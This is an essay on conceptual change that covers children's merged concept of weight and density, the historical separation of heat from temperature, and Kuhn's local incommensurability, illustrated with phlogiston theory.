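According to Smith and colleagues, if two components belong to a single concept, the child should never apply one of them separately and systematically in any context. In some contexts, the child should apply both to the same things unsystematically. The child also should not connect the components separately to other ideas or have any explicit belief about how the two are related.

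The sorting task meets the requirement of unsystematic use well, because within a few minutes the same child takes size into account for one block but not the next.

The data fit the requirement about separate use less well. When the researchers asked which cylinder was heavier, 38 of the 46 children showed no clear sign that density influenced them, so they seem to have judged by weight quite systematically. Smith and colleagues reply that holding one object in each hand draws attention to the difference in weight, and that no practice beforehand had drawn attention to size. This is plausible, but if a systematic answer can always be put down to what the situation made noticeable, it is hard to see what result would have counted against a merged concept. Eleven of the 46 children, including some of those 38, raise a similar problem with density. They mostly judged the bare cylinders by density,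 then went by weight with at least some of the wrapped blocks. Smith and colleagues suspect that these children had simply remembered which material was the heavy one.

The evidence about the children's explicit beliefs is mostly that they didn't express any. They said things like "steel is heavier" without keeping to either sense of "heavy". After watching a large piece of aluminium balance a small piece of steel, some of the youngest said that steel was the heavier kind of stuff, then predicted that pieces of equal size would weigh the same "because they weighed the same before". However, no child was asked to compare the two senses, so a child who could have explained the difference had little occasion to do so.

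### Is density just hard to work out?

One objection is that these children may understand density but be bad at judging it. The smallest steel block had a twelfth of the largest aluminium block's volume and about a quarter of its weight. To tell that the small block is the steel one, a child has to notice that the large block is heavier, but not by as much as it would be if both were the same metal. *Hands-On Exploration of Cubes' Floating and Sinking Benefits Children's Subsequent Buoyancy Predictions*, a study of Dutch kindergartens, treats density as a case of proportional reasoning, which is central to much of the mathematics children learn later.

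Smith and colleagues had evidence that task difficulty matters. The children went by weight almost twice as often in the forced choice as in the sorting task, although the misleading blocks were the same. Sorting allows a shortcut, because a child who has just handled a small aluminium block and then gets a small steel one only needs to notice that the new block is about the same size but much heavier.

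To find out whether children used this shortcut, the researchers counted how many blocks back the last helpful comparison had been. For children with a density/weight pattern, the last helpful comparison was on average 1.8 blocks back when they sorted a misleading block correctly and 3.1 when they got it wrong. For children with a weight pattern, the figures were nearly the same, at 2.4 and 2.5. So the children with a density/weight pattern were taking size into account some of the time, and the others weren't.

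This helps distinguish a merged concept from an absent one, but it does little to answer the objection. A child who understands density but has a weak grasp of proportion would also do better when the helpful comparison was recent.

The bare cylinders are a better test of whether difficulty with calculation explains the children's errors. The children could see which cylinder was brass and had just learned that brass is heavier than aluminium when the pieces are the same size, so they had nothing to work out. If calculation had been the only obstacle, they should have done much better here than in the forced choice. Only the eight- and nine-year-olds did, with 75% showing a density pattern for the bare cylinders compared with 33% in the forced choice. None of the 18 five-year-olds showed a density pattern in either task.

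An objector could still argue that a child with two concepts might have taken "a heavier kind of stuff" as just a long way of asking which was heavier. The practice with the wrapped blocks had included large pieces of aluminium that outweighed small pieces of steel, but the practice with the bare cylinders included no case where the object made of the lighter material weighed more. Smith and colleagues treat the failure to see which sense the question calls for as part of having only one concept. I think they are right about most five-year-olds, but the argument depends on how the children understood one unusual phrase.

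### Later evidence on ages and tasks

Later research placed the change at an older age. Researchers at TERC, a non-profit organisation for science education, used a version of the cylinder task with brass, aluminium and a hard black plastic. In TERC's *Distinguishing heavier from heavier kind of material*, fewer than 20% of children were consistently correct at the start of third grade, when American children are about eight. By the end of fifth grade, the figure was about 30% among children who had ordinary lessons, while special teaching raised it to over 60%. The TERC items were probably harder, since one pair consisted of slivers too light for anyone to feel a difference. Even so, the 75% that Smith and colleagues found among a dozen eight- and nine-year-olds from a private school looks unusually high.

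Kloos, Fisher and Van Orden (2010) pose a more serious challenge in *Situated Naïve Physics*. They asked 58 children and 21 adults whether cubes would sink or float. Half of the cubes were four times as dense as the others, and neither size nor weight alone revealed the answer. People were right 75% of the time when they held one cube at a time, but only 66% when given the same cubes in pairs. The difference appeared in every age group from six upwards, including the adults. In a second experiment, with single cubes only, five of ten four- and five-year-olds did better than chance.

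Kloos and colleagues conclude that such tasks reveal neither a stable misconception nor stable knowledge. They think people's answers depend on which differences the situation makes noticeable, a view close to diSessa's. The adult results are awkward for Smith and colleagues, because the adults presumably had separate concepts of weight and density but still did worse when a difference in weight interfered. So mixed answers alone don't show that someone has a merged concept.

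The successes of the four- and five-year-olds are less of a problem for Smith and colleagues, who already accept that most five-year-olds can notice when something is heavy for its size. They deny that these children recognise heaviness for size as a separate property of materials. The cubes couldn't test this, because they were wooden shells with lead and putty inside. According to *Preschoolers' Induction of the Concept of Material Kind to Make Predictions*, children who predict whether an object will float typically explain their answer by the object's size, weight or shape, not its material.

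### Translating "heavier stuff"

Suppose a five-year-old holds the 300-gram aluminium block and the 72-gram steel block, and says that the aluminium one is "heavier stuff". She is a composite, but children in the 1985 experiment gave answers like each of her others:

- When the two metals come in blocks of equal size, she says that the steel is heavier.
- Just after handling a small aluminium block, she puts the 72-gram block with the steel.
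- She says that a small and a large cylinder of aluminium are the same kind of stuff.
- After seeing a large piece of aluminium balance a small piece of steel, she expects pieces of equal size to balance too, "because they weighed the same before".
- When someone asks which of two cylinders is heavier, she picks a small brass one over a larger aluminium one that weighs more.

An adult might translate her remark as "the aluminium block weighs more", which makes it true. But under that translation, we would also expect her to say that the large aluminium cylinder is heavier stuff than the small one, and to put the 72-gram block with the aluminium.

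If her remark is interpreted as "Aluminium is denser than steel", it is a plain mistake about two metals. That interpretation also conflicts with what she says about blocks of equal size and with where she puts the 72-gram block.

A more generous translation is "the aluminium block weighs more, so it must be made of something denser". On this translation, she has both concepts and a false belief that connects them. That explains her prediction about the balance rather well, but not why she picked the brass cylinder when the question was only about weight and she could feel the weight of both. Few of the children made that mistake, so for most of them this translation is the hardest to rule out. The best evidence against it is that the children had practised with large aluminium pieces that outweighed small steel ones, which should have weakened such a belief.

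The translation "it weighs more or it is denser" fails for a different reason. The aluminium block weighs more and the steel block is denser, so under this translation each block is heavier stuff than the other. She should then be willing to say this of both blocks, but she says it of only one.

The adult could also translate some of the child's remarks with "weighs more" and others with "denser". With enough care, this can fit each answer taken separately, but it makes her reasoning about the balance invalid. That reasoning becomes "they weighed the same, so the materials are equally dense, so pieces of equal size will weigh the same", and equal weight doesn't imply equal density. The step is valid in her own terms because she has only one concept of heaviness. Carey, following Kuhn, makes the general point that a speaker's use of one term throughout matters to the meaning of what they say.

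An explanation works better than any of these translations. By "heavy" she means heavy compared with whatever she has in mind at the moment, which may be the block in her other hand or other things of the same size. An adult who knows this can follow her reasoning about the balance and expect her to change her answer about the steel block if she has just put down a small piece of aluminium.

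## Heat and temperature: a disputed case from the history of physics

Some historians suspect that past scientists merged the concepts of heat and temperature, but historians, psychologists and physicists disagree about the case. The only evidence is what those scientists wrote and the instruments they left behind, whereas a psychologist who suspects that a child has merged two concepts can test the child again with another block.

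One kilogram of water at 40°C is hotter than two kilograms at 30°C, but it holds less heat. A kilocalorie is the heat that warms one kilogram of water by one degree Celsius. Measured from 0°C, the heat in the hotter water is 40 kilocalories and the heat in the cooler water is 60. If you pour them together, the heats add up to 100 kilocalories, but the temperature of the mixture is about 33°C, not the sum of 70°C.

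Physicists call a quantity extensive if it adds up when you combine two bodies, and intensive if it doesn't. Heat is extensive, like weight, and temperature is intensive, like density. A body can also absorb heat without changing temperature. Melting a kilogram of ice at 0°C takes about 80 kilocalories and produces a kilogram of water that is still at 0°C.

(Strictly speaking, physicists now use "heat" only for energy passing from one body to another, and call what a body contains its internal energy. The older usage is simpler, and it is the one that matters for this history.)

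### The Florentine thermometers

The Accademia del Cimento was a small group of experimenters in Florence, active from 1657 to 1667. Two Medici brothers, Prince Leopold and Grand Duke Ferdinand II, founded it and took part in its work. Ferdinand had invented a sealed glass thermometer filled with alcohol, and the group used such instruments constantly. According to Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento*, the usual weather thermometer had a scale of 50 degrees. The alcohol stood at 13.5 in melting ice and nearly always reached about 40 in the summer sun. A museum note on the academy's book, *Saggi di naturali esperienze fatte nell’Accademia del cimento*, adds that Ferdinand used a thermometer to regulate egg incubators.

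Some of the group's experiments are hard to describe in modern terms. Cabinet's *An experiment in the Accademia del Cimento* quotes one from the book. The group put a curved mirror in front of 500 pounds of ice, with a very sensitive thermometer at its focus, to see whether the mirror could concentrate cold as it concentrates the sun's rays. Fenby's *Heat* (1987) describes several others. The Florentines weighed hot and cold objects to find out whether heat, which they took to be a substance, had weight. They also noticed that a thermometer left in sunlight soon stops rising, and explained that it was gaining as much heat as it was losing.

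In 1667 experimenters tried to find "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted", which a modern reader takes to mean tin's melting point, a temperature. They added melted tin to water and measured how far the water's temperature rose. But that rise depends on how much heat the tin gives up. By modern figures, about half of that heat comes out while the tin solidifies at a constant temperature.

Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey studied the academy's work in *When heat and temperature were one* (1983). As Carey later summarised their conclusion, the Florentines had a single concept, "degree of heat", which combined how hot something is with how strong an effect its heat can have. They never measured the two separately and, unlike later physicists, didn't try to find out how they were related. When they connected heat with mechanical effects, they used this one variable, which in modern terms sometimes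 referred to temperature and sometimes to amount of heat.

As with weight and density, two other explanations must be excluded. The Florentines might have had only one of the modern concepts, or they might have had both and believed that heat and temperature always rise and fall together.

The first alternative looks unlikely, because a thermometer reading in the sun is about temperature, and nobody would try to weigh a temperature. The second is harder to exclude. The tin experiment suggests that the experimenters didn't distinguish a temperature from an amount of heat, but they may have had no better method. Their alcohol thermometers would have been useless in molten tin, since alcohol boils at about 78°C and tin melts at about 232°C. Someone with both concepts might also have cooled the tin in water and calculated its original temperature from how much the water warmed. But that would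 have required knowing how much heat tin gives up per degree, and according to Fenby nobody measured this kind of quantity until James Watt did in about 1764.

Wiser and Carey's reading is plausible, but its main evidence is that the Florentines didn't measure heat and temperature separately or say how the two were related. People who distinguished the two but assumed they were perfectly correlated might also have done neither.

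### Joseph Black's two quantities

The Scottish chemist Joseph Black worked out his ideas about heat at the University of Glasgow between 1756 and 1766 but published none of them. The usual source is his lectures, which his former pupil John Robison edited after Black's death. Fenby warns that Robison had his own prejudices. Some of the clarity of the edited lectures may therefore come from Robison.

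In *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, Black starts from a fact that people had learned from thermometers. If a thousand different things, such as metals, stones, feathers and water, stand in an unheated room for a day, they all come to the same temperature. The Dutch professors Herman Boerhaave and Pieter van Musschenbroek had concluded from this that equal volumes of these things contain equal heat, whether gold, air or feathers. Black objected that this confused the quantity of heat with its "strength or intensity", by which he meant temperature.

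Boerhaave himself had asked Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit to mix water with mercury, the experiment that refutes this idea. Black explains the result with round numbers, using water at 100 degrees and an equal volume of mercury at 150. If the mercury were water, the mixture would settle halfway, at 125. It settles at 120 instead, so the mercury has cooled by 30 degrees while the water has warmed by only 20.

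Someone who measures heat only in degrees now has a problem, because ten degrees have gone missing. Black assumed that the water gained exactly the heat that the mercury lost. If C is the heat needed to warm a given volume of a substance by one degree, then

C(mercury) × 30 = C(water) × 20,

and mercury needs only two thirds as much heat per degree as water does. Black called C the substance's capacity for heat. If he was right, three measures of mercury and two of water should settle exactly halfway, and according to Boerhaave's account they did. (The modern figure for mercury is nearer 0.45 than two thirds, so the mixture in Black's example would really settle at about 116.)

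Black found support in an experiment by the Scottish doctor George Martine, who had put equal volumes of water and mercury at the same distance from a fire. Mercury is more than 13 times as dense as water, so people had expected it to warm 13 or 14 times more slowly, but it warmed almost twice as fast. If the fire gave both liquids the same heat, mercury must have a smaller capacity for heat than water.

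Black argued from everyday observations that ice absorbs a lot of heat as it melts without getting warmer. The accepted view was that ice at its melting point needs only a little more heat to turn into water. Black pointed out that if this were true, a warm day would melt a winter's snow within minutes, and the floods would sweep everything away. Instead, snow takes weeks to melt, and ice lasts all summer in an ice-house. Heat flows into the ice throughout this time, as anyone can tell by touching it, but a thermometer reads the same in the meltwater as in the ice. Black used the term "latent heat" for heat that is absorbed without raising the temperature.

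Black then measured the heat needed to melt ice. Fenby describes how he hung equal masses of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. In figures typical of the experiment, the water warmed by 14°F an hour and the ice took ten hours to melt. If both took in heat at the same rate, melting the ice took as much heat as warming the same mass of water by 140°F. In another trial, Black mixed ice with an equal mass of boiling water and got water at 50°F. The boiling water had cooled by 162°F and the melted ice had warmed by only 18°F, so the heat from the other 144°F of cooling had melted the ice. That is 80 degrees Celsius, which corresponds to the modern figure of 80 kilocalories per kilogram.

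Fahrenheit had also found that still water can cool several degrees below its freezing point without freezing. Shaking the glass then makes part of the water freeze at once, and the temperature jumps to the freezing point. This is baffling to someone with only one concept of heat, because the water appears to freeze by getting hotter. Black explained that the freezing part releases its latent heat into the rest. At eight degrees Fahrenheit below freezing, about an eighteenth of the water has to freeze to warm the whole to the freezing point, which agrees with Black's remark that only a small part freezes.

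Black's two discoveries, specific heat and latent heat, both relate heat to temperature. Specific heat is the amount of heat needed to warm a given mass of a substance by one degree, and it differs between substances. Latent heat is the heat a substance absorbs or releases when it changes state without changing temperature. Nobody could state either law using a single concept, "degree of heat", for both heat and temperature.

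Black thought that Boerhaave had confused the two quantities, but Boerhaave may instead have had two concepts and a false belief. To say that equal volumes at the same temperature contain equal heat, he had to distinguish the amount of heat in a body from the reading on the thermometer. William Irvine, Black's former student and assistant, more clearly had both concepts and a false belief. He held that the total heat in a body equals its capacity multiplied by its temperature above absolute zero, the point at which no heat is left. On this theory, ice takes in heat as it melts because water has a larger capacity than ice. Two of the theory's supporters used it to calculate absolute zero and got about −1400°F and −1500°F, while the true value is about −460°F. Irvine's theory is wrong, but a modern physicist can state it exactly and explain why it is wrong. Wiser and Carey think nobody can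 do that with what the Florentines said about degrees of heat.

### The case for continuity

The physicist Travis Norsen gives the most thorough defence of the opposite view. In *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* (2010), he argues that "temperature" has kept its meaning since the seventeenth century, through two large changes in theory.

Norsen first separates temperature from how warm something feels. After a winter night outdoors, a block of metal feels colder than a block of wood at the same temperature. Touch alone can't separate temperature from the other things that affect how warm something feels, so people needed an instrument. At first they thought thermometers measured felt warmth. Then the readings began to conflict with what they felt. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo found that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder. In 1710 somebody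 reported blowing air at a thermometer from bellows that had stood beside it for hours. The reading didn't change, though a draught feels cool. According to Norsen, people formed the concept of temperature by working through puzzles like these.

In the nineteenth century, physicists found out what temperature is in a gas. It is proportional to the average energy of the molecules' movement from place to place:

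average of ½mv² = (3/2)kT,

where m is a molecule's mass, v its speed and k a constant. Ludwig Boltzmann's work on entropy then led to a more general definition. A body's entropy is S = k log g, where g is the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside. Temperature is the energy it takes to raise the entropy by one unit, or T = dE/dS at constant volume.

For a simple gas, the newer definition leads to the earlier one. In a gas of N single atoms with total energy E, g grows as E to the power 3N/2. The entropy is then (3/2)Nk log E plus a constant, and differentiating with respect to E gives E/N = (3/2)kT, which is the earlier definition. The newer definition also covers things that have no molecules, such as radiation. As late as 1892, an encyclopedia writer called the phrase "temperature of space" meaningless, on the grounds that only matter can have a temperature.

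Norsen's best argument concerns the long dispute over what heat is. Some physicists thought it was a fluid, called caloric, and others thought it was the motion of particles. Both sides agreed about how hot particular objects were and how to measure this. Norsen argues that if they had meant different things by "temperature", they wouldn't have been disagreeing about anything.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend had used the same history to argue that the meaning did change. In classical thermodynamics, heat never flows by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. In statistical mechanics it occasionally does, though hardly ever in anything large enough to see. Feyerabend concluded that the two theories have incommensurable concepts of temperature. Norsen replies that the theories contradict each other about a law, and that they can do so only if "hotter" and "colder" mean the same in both.

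This is convincing about the two centuries after Black, but it has little bearing on the Florentines. Norsen grants that forming the concept of temperature probably also required distinguishing it from heat, and dates that process from Francis Bacon in 1620 to Black in the middle of the eighteenth century. The academy was active in the middle of that period. Yet Norsen also writes that modern physicists mean by "temperature" exactly what people in the seventeenth century meant. If the distinction wasn't complete until Black, that can't be true of everyone who used a thermometer in 1660.

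### How much did the thermometer matter?

The historian John McCaskey also doubts that there was a single break, but his account differs from Norsen's. In *History of ‘temperature’* (2020), he traces what people called "temperature" from the Middle Ages onwards and finds that the invention of the thermometer had little effect on the concept. Fahrenheit's reliable instrument mattered much more, as did William Thomson's (later Lord Kelvin's) work in the nineteenth century to turn the degree into a proper unit of measurement.

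McCaskey points out that people didn't need thermometers to distinguish how hot something is from how hot it feels. Potters judged their kilns by the colour of the clay, smiths knew the melting points of their metals, and cooks waited for butter to melt. Into the Renaissance and beyond, most people regarded hot and cold as two independent qualities, and McCaskey says the concept of temperature arose instead because they wanted to talk about combinations of such opposites.

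McCaskey's evidence weakens Norsen's account of where the concept of temperature came from. Norsen knows that the word once meant a balance of hot and cold, but treats what came after the thermometer as a new concept under an old name. The evidence also complicates Wiser and Carey's account. If hot and cold were two qualities, their later union on one scale was a coalescence, which was needed in addition to the separation of heat from temperature. The mirror experiment suggests that the Florentines could still treat cold as something that travels by itself.

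McCaskey and Fenby even disagree about what early users thought their thermometers measured. McCaskey says they never hesitated to call it temperature. Fenby says that before Black, some called it heat and most were ambiguous. Both could be right if the word "temperature" was itself ambiguous, in which case we can't tell from the word people used which quantity they had in mind.

Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, argues that Black's work around 1760 also made it possible to treat the differences between thermometer readings as amounts. Early instruments could only put bodies in order from cooler to hotter. Norsen dates true measurement much later, because only the theory of molecular motion gave a clear meaning to saying that one temperature is twice another.

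### Reference, definition or role in a theory

None of these authors disputes that Black drew a distinction that had been unclear before him. Much of their disagreement is about what must stay constant for a concept to count as the same concept.

Feyerabend, as Norsen reads him, identifies a concept with its definition. Physicists have defined temperature by thermometers, by molecular motion and by entropy, so on this view they have had three concepts. Norsen identifies a concept with the things it refers to, including everything still undiscovered about them. On that view, Black and the physicist Max Planck had the same concept, and Planck knew more about what it refers to. Carey, following Thomas Kuhn, holds that a concept also depends on which distinctions people draw with it and what they infer with it.

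A view based on reference works well when a word has one referent, but less well for "degree of heat". Someone who holds this view could say that the phrase always referred to temperature, and that the Florentines sometimes measured it badly. But then their remark about the thermometer in the sun makes no sense, because temperature doesn't flow in and out. Another option is to say, as Wiser and Carey do, that the phrase referred to temperature on some occasions and to heat on others.

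Norsen's account is compatible with this. Norsen argues that what people already knew when they formed the concept of temperature fixes what the word refers to, and that they can't fix it by pointing at an example, since nobody can point at a temperature. This implies, though Norsen doesn't say so, that people who don't yet know how heat and temperature differ may not have settled which of them a word refers to. Norsen and Carey could then agree about both the Florentines and Planck and still disagree about what a concept is.

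### Putting the Florentines into modern terms

A translator can handle much of the Florentines' writing by choosing a referent for each sentence. When the Florentines say that the summer sun brings the thermometer to 40 degrees, they are talking about temperature. The heat that enters a thermometer in sunlight and escapes again is an amount of energy. Reflected cold has no modern referent, but the translator can explain that the thermometer in front of the mirror radiated more heat towards the ice than it got back.

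The trouble starts when one sentence depends on another. A pound of tin that has just melted and a pound that is just about to melt have the same temperature, but the melted pound will warm a bucket of water about twice as much. Suppose a Florentine tries both and reasons that the melted tin warmed the water more, so it had a greater degree of heat, so it would drive a thermometer higher if the glass could withstand it. (The example is invented, but it uses the academy's own method.) The warming of the water depends on quantity of heat, while the thermometer reading depends on temperature. If "degree of heat" means quantity of heat, the prediction about the thermometer doesn't follow, and if it means temperature, the warmer water doesn't show that the melted tin had a greater degree of it.

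If the translator changes words halfway through, the argument is lost, as with the child's "heavier stuff", so Kuhn wouldn't call the result a translation. The translator can instead keep "degree of heat" and explain that the Florentines expected whatever warms water more to give a higher thermometer reading.

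## Incommensurability: terms that can be learned but not translated

Kuhn called this problem local incommensurability, meaning that a limited group of interdefined terms can't be translated into another language, while the rest can be translated normally. The word comes from mathematics, where the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. We can still compare the two lengths and say that the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side.

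Kuhn and Feyerabend both introduced the term "incommensurability" into the philosophy of science in 1962, and readers have often confused their claims. Both thought that when one theory replaces another, nobody can define all of the old theory's terms in the new one's vocabulary. But Feyerabend's claims were more sweeping, as Kuhn noted in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983). *Incommensurability in cognitive guise* (Khalidi, 1998) traces the difference to their views of meaning. Feyerabend held that a theory's basic principles govern the meaning of all its terms, so a real rival differs from it in every term. He ridiculed the opposite view as the "Swiss cheese theory" of meaning, in which people can fill a hole in a language without changing what the surrounding words mean. Kuhn was closer to that view, since he thought that only a small group of connected terms changes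 and that the other terms give both sides enough common ground to discuss the change.

Feyerabend's version implies that the predictions of two such theories can't contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives his example of the sentence "The ball fell down". To an Aristotelian it means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, and to a Newtonian it means that gravity pulled it towards the centre of the Earth. If one says that the ball fell and the other says that it didn't, they are not contradicting each other on Feyerabend's view. This is hard to believe, since both could check whether the ball fell by looking.

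Both philosophers thought that incommensurable theories could be compared. Feyerabend's main example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Albert Einstein predicted its statistics by assuming that heat is molecular motion. The success of that prediction counted against a thermodynamics without molecules, although Feyerabend considered the two theories incommensurable. Kuhn denied only that anyone could state two incommensurable theories in full in a single language.

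Kuhn's claim also depends on a strict sense of "translation". In this sense, a translator replaces sentences of one language with sentences of another that have the same meaning, using only words the second language already has. *Dubbing and Redubbing* contrasts this with learning the language, which Kuhn elsewhere calls interpretation. He thinks that with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can learn to understand anything said in another. But someone who becomes bilingual can't necessarily translate what they have learned into their first language.

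### Phlogiston

For much of the eighteenth century, many chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. They thought charcoal burns well because it contains a lot of phlogiston, which escapes into the air. In their theory, a metal is a compound of phlogiston and a powdery "calx". Heating the metal in air drives off the phlogiston and leaves the calx, and heating the calx with charcoal puts the phlogiston back. They also thought a candle goes out in a closed jar because air can hold only so much phlogiston.

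In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually brightly. He concluded that it was air with very little phlogiston in it, and called it dephlogisticated air. Antoine Lavoisier later called the same gas oxygen and held that burning things combine with it. His theory reclassified metals from compounds to elements and water from an element to a compound.

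Carey, following Kuhn, uses this case to show how terms can be interdefined. Phlogiston was the principle that makes things burn. A principle was a component that gives a substance its characteristic properties, and "element" in the old sense covered many things that modern chemists don't count as elements. Defining "phlogiston" therefore requires "principle", and explaining "principle" requires the old sense of "element". Modern chemistry has no concept of a principle. It explains why sodium burns and salt doesn't by the arrangement of their electrons, not by a fiery component in sodium.

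The break was less sudden than this suggests. Mètode's *Principles, elements and substances* points out that Lavoisier's theory included a new principle of heat, caloric, which burning things release. Lavoisier also thought oxygen gave acids their acidity, and chose its name, which means "acid-former". He could probably have explained Priestley's "principle" to a colleague more easily than a chemist could today.

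People rarely learn such terms from definitions. Kuhn describes how physics students learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together, from examples and from the laws that contain them. One student may learn what "mass" means from Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and later learn the law of gravity as a discovery about masses. Another may learn "mass" from the law of gravity and later learn the second law as the discovery. They will agree about every measurement until an observation conflicts with the theory. Then the student who learned "mass" from the second law can consider changing only the law of gravity, and the other student can consider changing only the second law.

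### A disjointed text or a gloss

The obvious way to translate phlogiston theory is to replace "releases phlogiston" with "absorbs oxygen", and this works surprisingly well. Burning charcoal does absorb oxygen. A candle goes out in a closed jar because the oxygen has run low, where Priestley would have said that the air was full of phlogiston. "Dephlogisticated air" becomes "air with a lot of oxygen", which is correct.

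A problem with translating "phlogiston" as "lack of oxygen" is that phlogiston was supposed to be a substance, and a lack of oxygen isn't one. In the 1780s Priestley heated calx in "inflammable air", which we call hydrogen, and found that the gas disappeared as the calx turned into metal. He concluded that inflammable air was phlogiston. Under this translation, he concluded that hydrogen is a lack of oxygen.

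A more careful translator can choose a modern term for each occasion. Consider three claims, simplified from what Priestley believed at that time:

- A candle burns brightly in dephlogisticated air because this air has little phlogiston and readily takes up more.
- A candle goes out in phlogisticated air because this air can't take up any more phlogiston.
- Calx turns into metal in inflammable air because it takes up phlogiston.

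The translator might write that a candle burns brightly in oxygen and goes out in nitrogen, and that metal oxides turn into metal in hydrogen. These statements are true and name the right gases, but the words "oxygen", "nitrogen" and "hydrogen" don't show why Priestley put them together. In the original, the movement of one substance, phlogiston, explains all three facts. A modern chemist can also connect them, through oxygen, but that is Lavoisier's explanation.

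Kuhn called the result of such replacements "a disjointed text". The modern text has to use "oxygen" in one place, "oxygen-enriched air" in another and different phrases elsewhere. Carey adds that using the single word "dephlogisticated" in every case mattered to Priestley, because he thought all dephlogisticated substances shared a property that explained their other properties.

The translator's other option is to keep "phlogiston", "principle" and "element" and explain in an opening gloss how Priestley used them. Readers can then follow his arguments and guess what he would say about a new experiment. In Kuhn's strict sense this isn't a translation either, because the gloss teaches readers some of Priestley's language.

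The gloss adds a few words to English, but Kuhn argues that speakers have to keep them apart from the words they already use. He holds that two kinds of thing can't overlap unless one includes the other, as "animal" includes "dog". For the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, the sun was a planet and the Earth wasn't, while Copernicus held the opposite. "Planets orbit the sun" makes no sense to someone who counts the sun as a planet. An astronomer can learn both uses of "planet" but has to know which one a speaker means. A list of Ptolemy's seven planets is enough to show what he was talking about, but no such list exists for phlogiston.

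The two sides could still compare their theories, because both could weigh substances and report the weights without using either "phlogiston" or "oxygen". A hundred grams of mercury turn into about 108 grams of red calx, which is awkward for a theory in which the metal has lost something. Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* describes an argument of this kind by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who grants that at first neither theory clearly fitted the evidence better, but argues that the phlogiston theories couldn't account for new evidence from the 1780s, especially about weights.

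### What was in Priestley's flask?

Kitcher explains incommensurability through reference, and Carey builds on his account. People can fix what a word refers to in several ways, such as by giving a description or pointing to an example. Together, these ways make up the word's reference potential. Priestley could pick out dephlogisticated air as the gas that comes from heated mercury calx, which is oxygen. He could also pick it out as what remains when air loses its phlogiston, the principle that burning things supposedly give off. Nothing fits that second description, because "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Priestley's theory assumed that both methods picked out the same thing.

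This explains how Priestley's contemporaries could understand him even if they rejected his theory, since they only had to work out which gas he meant. It is less clear how to tell which method fixed the reference on a given occasion. When Priestley wrote that dephlogisticated air was good to breathe, he was presumably thinking of both the gas in his flask and his theory about it. We take him to mean the gas because we know about oxygen, but Priestley had no reason to separate the two.

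Hartry Field's account suits words that have more than one good candidate. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument, from *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), that Newton's "mass" partially refers to two quantities. In relativity, a body's proper mass m₀ is the same at every speed, while its relativistic mass grows with its speed v:

m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²),

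where c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 25% larger. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, it is larger by only about five parts in a billion, so Newton had no occasion to notice that there were two quantities.

Newtonians held that mass doesn't change with speed, which is true only of proper mass. They also held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. On Field's view, a sentence is true if it is true for both candidates and false if it is false for both, so each Newtonian claim is neither true nor false. Their conjunction is false because each candidate makes one of them false. Unlike the disjointed text, this approach keeps the same candidate for "mass" throughout a passage.

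Partial reference works fairly well for "dephlogisticated air", which might refer to oxygen or to air rich in oxygen. A candle burns better than usual in both, so Priestley's claim about the candle is true either way. Partial reference doesn't help with "phlogiston". Hydrogen and the lack of oxygen are candidates, but neither makes enough of what the chemists said true.

Hilary Putnam argued that reference usually stays the same even when theories change completely. On his view, people fix the reference of "gold" with samples, and the word then refers to anything of the same kind, regardless of what they believe about it. Kuhn largely accepts this for gold, but he objects to Putnam's claim that "water" already referred to H₂O in 1750. Ice and steam are H₂O too, but for chemists in 1750 water was essentially liquid. "Liquid H₂O" picks out the right stuff but relies on two properties, and Putnam's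 theory was meant to avoid deciding which properties are essential. Kuhn concedes that everyday speakers, unlike chemists, have used "water" much as they use "gold".

On Putnam's view, "dephlogisticated air" always referred to oxygen, because the gas in Priestley's flask was a sample of it. There was no comparable sample of phlogiston, unless hydrogen counts as one. If so, "phlogiston" referred to hydrogen, and most of what Priestley said about burning charcoal was false.

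McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, discusses Howard Sankey's objection that two theories can contradict each other as long as they share reference. That is probably true, at least for the gas in the flask, which Priestley thought was air without phlogiston and Lavoisier thought was something else. Shared reference helps us compare the theories, which Kuhn always accepted was possible, but it doesn't give us a modern wording for Priestley's reasons. McDowell points out that Kuhn called the causal theory of reference "a great advance" and used it to trace what stays constant between theories.

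### Davidson's objection

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that the idea of a wholly untranslatable conceptual scheme makes no sense. If we can't translate any of the noises some creatures make, we have no evidence that the noises express beliefs, and so no reason to say that the creatures have a different conceptual scheme rather than none. Elucidations, a philosophy blog, uses this argument against Kuhn on the grounds that we can translate old scientific paradigms into our own language.

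The argument is strong against complete untranslatability, but phlogiston theory isn't completely untranslatable. Most of what Priestley wrote about candles, mice and mercury needs no explanation, and historians use those passages to work out the rest. Carey gives a similar answer to people who think Kuhn must be wrong because histories of science exist. Historians don't have to translate every term, because they can learn the old language and teach it to their readers.

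Another of Davidson's arguments, about partial failures of translation, is a bigger problem for Kuhn. To interpret people at all, we have to assume they are right about most things. When one of their remarks still sounds wrong, we can say either that they have a different concept or that they share our concepts and have a false belief. Davidson thought no evidence could force us to choose one explanation over the other.

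We can describe Priestley's error in plain English as a false belief. He believed that burning things give off a certain substance, and they don't. This captures much of the theory, but it doesn't explain why he thought the same substance made metals shiny or why he identified it with hydrogen. If we add those beliefs and an account of what a principle was supposed to do, we have written the gloss. Davidson may be right that there is no further fact about whether the difference lies in concepts or beliefs, but the translator has to do the same amount of explaining either way.

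### Rivals who understood each other

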